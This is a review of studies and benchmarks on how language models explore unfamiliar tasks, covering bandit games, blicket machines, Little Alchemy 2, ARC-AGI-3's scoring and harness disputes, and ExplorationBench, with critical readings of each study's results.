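More recent work shows that models can still explore poorly in an even easier game. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among three options that always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. One try of each is enough to find the best. The researchers changed only the options' names, and scored each model from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15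 or 0.16, about the same as UCB. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, scoring between 0.29 and 0.47.

The researchers then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Qwen3 scored between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game, and OLMo between 0.79 and 1.00. These names mostly did not mislead Gemini, but it scored 0.56 in a clothing game where the misleading names drew on general knowledge about what people wear. Trying "Highest" first is reasonable, but staying with it is a mistake when checking the other two options would take only two turns.

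OLMo and Qwen3 were also much more likely to try something else after a negative payoff than after a positive one. Whether a payoff is positive or negative doesn't show whether another option is better, so the models seem to have started with an expectation about what a good reward looks like. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and none of their models was among the strongest of 2026. Their results show that a model can explore well with neutral names and hardly at all with suggestive ones, but they don't show how common this is in the leading models.

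### Little Alchemy 2

Players of Little Alchemy 2 create new options as they combine elements, unlike slot-machine players, who know all their options from the start. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave four models 500 attempts each and compared them with the people whose games Brändle and colleagues had analysed.

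| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People, within 500 attempts | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human average is a low standard because 90% of the players stopped before 500 attempts. The three models that scored below it may have been further behind people than the table suggests, and o1 may have been less far ahead.

Pan and colleagues also estimated what guided each player's choices. Players trying to reduce uncertainty pick seldom-used elements, while those seeking empowerment, as the study uses the word, pick elements that are likely to lead to many others. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The Llama models and GPT-4o gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Making the models' outputs more random led them to try more unfamiliar elements,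 but not more promising ones.

The paper's title comes from an analysis of the layers through which Llama 3.1 70B processes its input. The researchers searched for the layers whose activity best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's eventual choice. Uncertainty and the choice showed up in the first two layers, whereas empowerment showed up most clearly at layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has worked out which elements are promising. When they switched off the feature most closely related to empowerment, the model relied on empowerment even less, which is some evidence that the feature matters. Switching off the corresponding feature for uncertainty made most of the model's moves invalid, so that result is weak evidence about exploration in particular.

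Of the four models, only o1 reasons at length before it answers, so its success fits the idea that the others chose too quickly. But o1 differs from them in other ways, and the researchers couldn't inspect its layers. Leading models now generally reason before they act, so the paper's title probably describes older models better than current ones.

Like human players, a model can also rely on what it already knows about the elements, and recipes for Little Alchemy 2 are easy to find online. The score of 177 is therefore good evidence that o1 can search a large space of familiar things, but weaker evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar environment. A version whose elements have no recognisable meaning, like the one Brändle and colleagues gave to people, would be a better test of that.

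### Blickets

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket machine into a text game. The model typed commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, chose when to stop, and then answered questions about which objects were blickets. Models of several families and sizes, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably solved "any" rules but had trouble with "all" rules. Different prompts didn't remove the gap, and performance fell further as the game became more complex.

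Part of the gap comes from the task. Suppose that two of four objects are blickets. Under an "any" rule, testing each object alone identifies the blickets in four tests, because only they light the machine. Under an "all" rule, the machine stays dark in all four tests, which leaves 11 possible sets of blickets. Four more tests, each leaving off a different object, identify the right set. This simple plan takes twice as many tests for an "all" rule, even for a player with no bias.

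Two other results show that the models were also biased. Even after GX-Chen and colleagues allowed for how well random play did under each rule, the best models eliminated possibilities less efficiently under "all" rules than under "any" rules. When given a text version of the ambiguous evidence that Lucas and colleagues had shown to children and students, the models interpreted it much as adults do, favouring the more usual "any" rule.

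The researchers reduced the bias without retraining the models. They had a model list many different hypotheses, treated them all as equally likely, and told it to choose actions that would rule out as many as possible. The model updated the list after each result and repeated the process. With enough hypotheses on the list, the models did as well under "all" rules as under "any" rules in a game with eight objects. They could evidently choose informative tests once unusual hypotheses were listed and given the same weight as the others.

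GPT-5 has since closed most of the gap. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 102 adults a version with four objects, two of which worked the machine. The researchers called these objects "nexioms" so that players would be less likely to recognise the task. To succeed, a player had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule.

| Player | "Any" rule solved | "All" rule solved | Average tests when an "all" rule was solved |
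|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human players on "all" rules. However, they selected those players, six for each rule, for having made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 solved a larger share of both kinds of rule than the adults as a whole, and used slightly fewer tests on the "all" rules it solved. The top players searched more efficiently, averaging 8.5 tests, close to the eight that the simple plan needs. The 24 games for each rule used only six different arrangements, each played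 four times with the models' randomness turned down, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate problems would.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines whether a model tries to challenge its own ideas, which a count of successes doesn't show. In its blicket game, the model alternates between stating a guess and running a test for 45 turns, so the researchers can compare the number of tests that fit the current guess with the number that don't. A model that only runs tests that fit may be showing confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. But such a test can still be a good one if a rival hypothesis predicts a different result, so the ratio of the two counts is best read alongside the information gain.

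### A fixed rule and a changing world

In all the blicket games, the rule stays the same and the player needs to remember only a few results. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined how models do when they have to learn for longer and the rules may change. The 2025 journal version includes results for newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini.

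The researchers began with a task called Feature World, in which objects differ in features such as colour and shape, and a fixed, hidden rule determines which ones give a reward. In the simpler version, the rule is a single feature, such as being blue. If a blue cube gives no reward, neither "blue" nor "cube" can be the rule, so the best next choice is an object that is neither. A blue ball would test only one new feature, because blue has already been ruled out. The researchers allowed each model as many tries as an ideal player could ever need, and counted how often it found an object that gave a reward.

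Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two Gemini 2.5 models matched the ideal player or came very close, even as the number of colours grew. When the rule required two features together, such as blue and cube, most models did much worse. GPT-4o did no better than random choice once there were more than seven colours, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the ideal. In a small trial with video of a three-dimensional room, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose objects efficiently while a person carried out its instructions. It made visual errors in 8 of 15 attempts, and these probably limited its performance more than its choice of tests did.

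The models had more trouble with Alchemy, a game unrelated to Little Alchemy 2. The player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, then puts them in a cauldron to score. The hidden rules that determine each potion's effect and each stone's value stay the same for ten rounds, so a player can use potions to experiment early and score more later. Sawyer and colleagues compared the models with a simple strategy that dips stones in potions at random, without using anything learned in earlier rounds. In earlier work, agents trained on a billion episodes of the game had not done significantly better than that strategy.

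Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. No model's score improved significantly over the ten rounds. Gemini seems to have learned enough in the first round to play well from the start, but the others played badly throughout.

The researchers then asked each model to summarise what it had seen after every round. The summaries added no new information, since the full record was already in the model's input. Yet average scores rose for every model, and all except o4-mini now improved significantly from round to round. The models had already collected useful evidence without making full use of it. Adding good note-taking to a harness can therefore make a model look like a better explorer even if the model chooses its experiments no better than before.

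To test whether the models could adapt, the researchers changed the hidden rules after ten rounds without telling the models. With summaries and some background information about the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores dropped at first and then recovered fully. GPT-4o had improved before the change but afterwards did no better than the random strategy, so a model that learns one set of rules may still fail to adapt when they change. Without the summaries and background, Gemini's and Claude's scores collapsed too.

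Each condition had only ten games, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Sawyer and colleagues see no fundamental barrier, and one of their comparisons supports this view because the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same help, did no better than chance even before the rules changed. The experiments with drifting slot machines suggest the same weakness in models from the same period. The evidence that the leading models of late 2026 can choose a good test in a small, fixed world is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they cope when that world changes.

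### What short tasks leave out

A short task can hide how much poor exploration hurts performance, as the 100-press game did with GPT-4. Unlike a long project, it also doesn't require a player to decide which of thousands of earlier observations are still relevant.

The formats are well known too. Textbooks on learning algorithms explain slot-machine tasks and their solutions, and psychologists have published on blickets since 2000. In Austin and colleagues' experiments, OLMo had difficulty exploring at all unless the prompt described the task as a multi-armed bandit. It may have learned how to handle bandit problems but failed to recognise that choosing between fields to farm was one. Renaming blickets "nexioms" removes the most obvious clue, but a model can still recognise the task from the machine, the four objects and the choice between two rules.

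Those rules are simple, and the machine never gives a false result. Scientists often have to work with faulty instruments, unrepresentative samples and hidden causes that affect both things they are comparing. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of AI scientists leave out these difficulties, and they build games that include them. In these games, a test that looks decisive may need repeating or may not answer the question at all.

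GX-Chen and colleagues also called the model "an intelligent, curious agent" in their prompt, told it to think about exploring efficiently, and said it would have to name the blickets and the rule. So the model didn't have to notice that something was unknown or decide that it was worth finding out.

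## Games with no stated rules or goals

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 gets far less help than one playing a blicket game. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, when the best AI model scored 0.5%. In November a model scored 100%. Better exploration may explain the increase, but the score also depends on how the foundation counts moves, how much a model can remember during a game and how much it has practiced on similar games.

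### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game offers some of seven actions: pressing one of five keys, undoing a move or selecting a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. In the public game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier.

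*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also judged two games too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so studying the public ones should help less than it would with an ordinary test.

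The foundation also tested whether levels could be won by luck. It had programs play at random for up to a million steps, and any level after the first failed the test if random play beat it. Introductory levels had more leeway. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20, another public game, once in 355 attempts.

These checks rule out luck but not systematic search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It tried as many of those actions as it could to find a winning combination, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation scores action efficiency against a human baseline, partly to penalise this kind of search.

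### The people behind the baseline

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Each attended a 90-minute session and tried about nine games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and anyone still playing after 20 minutes was prompted to finish. The foundation paid each participant between $115 and $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. Around ten people tried each game, and the foundation included it in the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

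The ARC Prize Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which doesn't mean that a typical person solves a typical game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation, lists 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of them (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the test's own scale.

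The payments gave people a reason to finish quickly but little reason to save moves, since pressing a key takes almost no time. A model can think at length before each move without losing points. Some of the difference in move counts between people and models may therefore come from caution. People also had several games to get used to the format, whereas a model starts each game afresh.

### How the score works

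The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI took. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores 0. Only moves that affect the game count, so private reasoning is free.

The score for a game is

E = min(Σ w over completed levels / Σ w over all levels, Σ w·S / Σ w over all levels)

where w is the level's number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. The first term limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, however quickly the AI completed them. The final score is the average over all games.

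Suppose that a model finishes five levels of a six-level game.

| Level | Baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 132% | 5.29 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 11.07, so the game scores 52.7%. A player who completes five levels can score at most 15/21, or 71.4%.

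For each level, the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%. With a 115% maximum, the model in the example scores 49.4%. The formula also assumes five levels per game, although the design requires at least six.

Squaring penalizes slow play heavily. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing that level one move later would have earned less than 4%. But the model also loses the chance to play the later levels, so a slow learner that was about to understand the game could lose much more than 4%.

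The human baseline changed soon after the launch. In March it was the second-best player's move count on each level, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. In April the foundation switched to the median player's count and raised the cap to 115%. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, and it thought a poor result on one level was pulling down the scores of players who had done well on all the others. The paper's April revision includes both changes, and the September report on GPT-6 Astra also uses the median.

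At the time, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They may matter more for a model that plays about as well as people. Under the new limit, a model can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that 100% means it did. In a six-level game, a model that earned 115% on the first five levels could take about a quarter more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

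The median covers only the people who finished the level. If four of ten people finish, the baseline is the third best of those four, which is a higher standard than a typical tester's performance. The baseline can also depend on very few people. For the last level of the game that only two people finished, it is the slower of the two.

The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing the measure that gives the desired result. The complaint is fair about the 100% figure, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored about 48%, but even that was far above any model's score that spring. The post also objects that the scoring hides performance above the human level. The limit on scores does hide it, so once models approach 100%, their raw move counts are more informative than their scores.

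### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it grows long, using features the company built for its own model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

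The foundation announced the results of its yearly competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the later model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and gives standard-harness scores for two rivals.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
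| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but the score was presumably obtained with the Provider Adapter. If so, the harness changes the order of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when each model has its company's memory features, and Fable 5.2 leads when they all have to rely on notes.

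Most other models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89% on the foundation's original grid puzzles, where the player sees all the evidence at once, but only 2.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Meta's Muse Spark Open also scores 89% on the puzzles, but only 0.4% on the games. Being able to find a rule in supplied evidence is therefore not enough to do well at the games, though these results don't show whether the models struggle with exploring, remembering or planning.

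With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understood it. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even on games they eventually solved, which was still true of systems that search by brute force.

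Despite the saving in moves, Astra cost more to run than human testers. Its runs on the 55 semi-private games cost about $475 per game with the standard harness and $342 with the Provider Adapter, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### What earlier models got wrong

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which both scored under 0.5%. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

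The most common failure was to identify an action's effect but not its purpose. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container to the right position before dipping it, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted moves testing controls that the real game did not have. The adults who expected a single blicket to start the machine made a similar mistake, but the models' assumptions came from superficial similarities between games.

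Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the next one required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept its theory, decided it had to click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

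The models' weaknesses differed too. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and follow it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble committing to it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then kept considering whether the game was Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

In most of these cases the model had already seen the evidence it needed, as the models playing Alchemy had before they wrote summaries. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either model chose its probes, and they may not even measure how well it reasoned. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost its private reasoning after every move in the foundation's harness, which could easily make a model keep returning to ideas it had already considered. GPT-5.5's official score came from the same kind of harness,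 although the foundation used a separate mode to get readable explanations from it.

### What Astra's notes show

Astra's notes from successful games are compact and precise. ARC Prize found that the model invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. In a game with adjustable bars, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, changes to the bars of colours 8 and 10. Other notes give the coordinates of the cell that performs each operation. In another game, Astra recorded the turn, its character's position and direction, and whether the character was carrying anything.

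Notes like these connect what an action does to what the player is trying to achieve, a connection Opus 4.7 didn't make in the painting game. They are good evidence that Astra had a usable model of the rules when it wrote them, but weaker evidence of how it discovered those rules, because the published examples come from hundreds of frames into a game and mostly record conclusions. The foundation also can't see Astra's private reasoning, so the notes may leave out hypotheses that Astra tested and rejected.

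Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, provides better evidence of hypothesis testing because it let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how patrols moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen. The updating stage of exploration requires this kind of check, and Astra set it up without being told to. But the human testers had no programming tools, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

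### The dispute over memory

The disagreement about harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI objected that the foundation was testing the model without the memory it normally has. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, and its own products let them do so. Restoring that memory and summarising old moves nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut its output to about a sixth.

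The foundation originally held that a system with general intelligence shouldn't need special outside help. It worried that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. As an extreme demonstration, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

The foundation also described an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness worked on one new game but not on the other. This only partly supports the foundation's conclusion that success with a harness doesn't carry over to new games.

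Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished harnesses that contain knowledge of the test from general settings available to every customer. He considered the general settings acceptable, even if they differ between companies, as long as everyone reports them and the cost. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses, but still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard one.

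The harness made Astra's 99.9% possible, but the model also mattered. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, scored only 38.3% with the same two memory features, even though it played public games that are easier than the ones Astra played. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the score to the harness.

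More elaborate harnesses can close much of the gap between models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and use it to plan. Without changing the weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% and a combination of Claude models scored about 99%. These scores cover only the public games, and they overstate what a single attempt would achieve because the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

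A less specialised harness can also score highly. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes giving Opus 5 little more than a record of the game and ordinary tools for searching files and running code. Opus 5 scored 99.95%, presumably on the public games too, compared with 30.2% in the official test. But tools and memory don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness from May that had both and scored 5.2%.

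### Is remembering part of exploring?

A move count can't distinguish a player that forgets what it has seen from one that chooses its probes badly. Suppose a player presses a key and sees a block turn. If it remembers this, pressing the key again in the same situation has an expected information gain of 0 bits, because these games contain no chance. If it has forgotten, the second press is as informative as the first, so repeating it is sensible, but it still counts as another move.

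However, choosing well takes more than memory. Two players with identical records can still differ in what they try next, and that difference is closer to what psychologists measured when children chose between toys. An evaluator could isolate it by giving several models the same record of a half-finished game and comparing their next moves.

The Provider Adapter offers the fairer comparison with people, because human testers could remember their thoughts from move to move. Under the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and can rely only on its notes. Playing well under that condition is impressive, but nobody tested people under it.

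The standard harness also measures the useful skill of deciding what will matter later. A scientist who fills a notebook with irrelevant detail may lose the one observation that would have explained the experiment. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra with this harness may come from taking better notes rather than exploring better.

The foundation did not test the Provider Adapter's two features, preserving the reasoning and summarising the record, separately, so it isn't clear which helps more. At its lowest reasoning setting, "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Summarising the record may therefore matter more than preserving the reasoning, at least at that setting. More reasoning made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, compared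 with a range of 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness.

If the harness counts as part of the agent, which Abel and colleagues would allow for some choices of the agent's boundary, then Astra with the Provider Adapter is a better learner than Astra without it. An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves needs to give each model the same kind of memory, and should report which kind.

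### Practice on similar games

A model might also have improved because its developers trained it on games like these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could have happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. A developer has a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the model has seen puzzles similar to almost any the test could contain. The same method could work for games, since a program can check whether a player has won.

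The foundation excludes systems it knows were prepared specially for the test, but outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data. Developers have had public examples of the format since 2025. Testing closed models on the semi-private games also means sending the games to the companies' servers, which the foundation accepts as a small risk.

Special preparation helps. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that can run offline, according to Faisal, while many general-purpose models score below 10%. Competitors may build systems solely for these games.

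It is unknown whether such preparation explains the scores of Astra and its rivals. It is reasonable to suspect so, because the leading score with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. But Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without training it, so much of the necessary ability was already there in July. The same model had won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ended. That suggests some general skill at new games, although a commercial card game comes with stated rules and resembles many others.

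Practice on similar games would limit what the result shows without making it worthless. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games will press each key once, look for a pattern to copy and expect later levels to build on earlier ones. They still have to discover the rules of the next game, but much of their strategy for doing so has become routine. The score would then measure skill at exploring small puzzle games, and would be weaker evidence of how well the player would explore a laboratory or an unfamiliar office system. The private games protect against memorised solutions, but a system could still have practised a general approach to the genre.

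### What a low move count can show

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra's result. It describes the test as tightly bounded, with deterministic games that have fixed rules and goals, unlike the complex, open-ended real world. It plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will focus on whether systems can invent new ideas.

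Exploration is easier in these games because their rules are fixed and involve no chance. A player never has to repeat an experiment to check whether the result was a fluke, and one that seeks surprise can't get stuck watching random noise. The games therefore can't show whether a model is seeking surprise or information, or how it would cope with unreliable evidence.

A low move count is also ambiguous, because the score counts both the moves used to learn the game and those used to carry out a plan. The foundation's human data offer a rough way to separate the two, because the foundation also estimated the fewest moves that someone who already understood each game would need. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 15 moves and the median person takes 40. That person used 25 moves on learning and mistakes. A model with Astra's average saving would take about 19 moves, leaving only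 about four for learning and mistakes.

Those four moves might be well-chosen probes, or the model might have guessed most of the rules from the look of the screen or from earlier levels and had little left to explore. Both abilities are valuable, and both earn the same score. An evaluator could tell them apart by changing one rule without changing how the game looks. A model that was testing its ideas should notice within a few moves, whereas one that relied on its first guess would keep playing by the rules it had guessed.

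## Tests that separate gathering evidence from using it

A single final score combines the effects of a system's prior knowledge, its choice of experiments, and how well it draws conclusions and acts on them. Evaluators can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a system solves 60% of a set of tasks after exploring. If it solves only 5% without exploring, its prior knowledge explains little of the score. If it still solves 60% when given the results of someone else's experiments, its choice of experiments made no difference. If it solves only 65% when told all the rules, most of its failures come from using the rules rather than finding them. *ExplorationBench* makes all three comparisons.

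### Two worlds with faulty manuals

One of its worlds is the small programming language whose manual is wrong about numbers. The language has 31 rules to discover, and familiar words are often misleading. For example, `SHATTER` multiplies. No instruction adds, so programs have to build addition from other operations. The other world is a system of formal logic with 24 altered rules of inference. Some of its theorems have no proof, and the right answer to those is to decline. Both worlds keep some rules unchanged, so a system can't assume that everything familiar is false.

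A system starts with the manual and a few worked examples. It then explores for four rounds, with up to 12 calls to the environment in each. Each call runs a program or checks a proof and returns the result. After each round, the evaluator makes copies of the conversation that have no access to the environment. In these copies, the system gives its account of the rules and answers 70 held-out tasks, three times each. The evaluator then discards the copies, so the system learns nothing from the test. A computer program marks the answers.

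The researchers ran ten systems three times in each world and ranked them by their best run. Claude Opus 5 led in the programming world with 89.0%, and Grok 4.6 led in the logic world with 81.0%. The ten did not include the models that scored 97% or more on ARC-AGI-3.

Prior knowledge was almost useless in the programming world, where no run scored above 15.7% before exploring. In the logic world, where parts of standard logic still work, initial scores ranged from 33.8% to 51.9%. Extra thinking did not make up for a lack of evidence in the programming world, where systems given four extra rounds to think, but no results from the environment, scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. One of them, Kimi K3, stated 16 rules correctly after the worked examples but only one at the end, because it had rejected patterns it had already explained.

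### One probe, step by step

GPT-5.6 Sol made an especially useful probe of `PLUCK`, an instruction that picks an item from a list by its position, in its first round. According to the manual, positions start at zero, but they actually start at one. The system had already worked out from the examples that the language XORs each number with 27.

1. It made the list 1, 2, 3, 4, writing each number in disguise. To get a 2, for example, it had to write 25.
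2. It asked for the items at positions 0, 1, 2 and −1. If the manual were right, the answers would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, since −1 conventionally means the last item.
3. The hidden rule moves every position back by one. Position 1 gives the first item and position 2 the second, while position 0 wraps round to the last item and −1 gives the one before it. The answers are therefore 4, 1, 2 and 3.

All four answers contradict the manual. The probe was informative because the items were all different, so each answer showed which position it came from. A list of four 5s would have returned 5s under either rule. The probe also depended on the earlier discovery about numbers, because a system that wrote a plain 2 would have asked for position 25 in a list of four items.

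The same call tested `CARVE`, which cuts out part of a list and has a similar shift. At least one of these two rules matters in 51 of the 70 tasks. By the end of the round, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 28 of the 31 rules correctly and its accuracy had risen from 11.0% to 81.9%, although the round's other calls must have contributed too. Other systems showed the same pattern. In 12 of the 13 cases where accuracy rose by at least 30 points between tests, the system had just stated the `CARVE` rule correctly for the first time.

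### Does it matter who chooses the experiments?

*ExplorationBench* compares free exploration with two conditions in which the system does not choose what to try. In a replay, the system receives the exact probes from the best of its three runs, but it still reads each result and revises its ideas. With fixed probes, every system receives the same series of randomly generated programs or proofs.

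In the programming world, median accuracy was 67.4% with free exploration, 41.2% with replays and 5.7% with fixed probes. Nine of the ten systems did better when they chose their own probes than when they replayed them. The environment is not random, so a replayed probe returns the same result as before. The researchers conclude that the difference comes from designing the experiments.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 67.4% comes from each system's best run out of three, while each replay score comes from a single run. Picking the best of three favours runs in which the system happened to interpret its results well, as well as runs with good probes. A replay keeps the good probes but not the lucky interpretation, so some drop is likely even if choosing probes makes no difference. Averaging each system's three runs instead lowers the median for free exploration to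 43.0%, only about 2 points above the replays. But this comparison is biased the other way, because the average includes runs with poor probes and the replays do not. The true benefit of choosing probes is probably between the two estimates, or about 2 to 26 points.

The researchers repeated the replay for one system, Hy4 preview, and got 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. The system's best run when choosing its own probes scored higher, at 63.3%, but the replays had a slightly higher average, 34.6% against 30.2%. Replaying the probes from every run several times, for every system, would give a much clearer answer.

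The gap between replays and fixed probes is more convincing, because both conditions used single runs and gave the system no choice. The systems learned far more from good experiments than from random ones. But random programs are a low standard, and nobody tested a series of experiments that an expert had designed to teach the rules. The results therefore don't show that a system learns more from its own experiments than from an expert's.

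In the logic world, free exploration and replays differed by a median of only 0.2 points, even though the scoring favoured free exploration. Replays beat fixed proofs by a median of 22.1 points. The quality of the experiments therefore mattered in both worlds, but letting the system design them seems to have helped only in the programming world.

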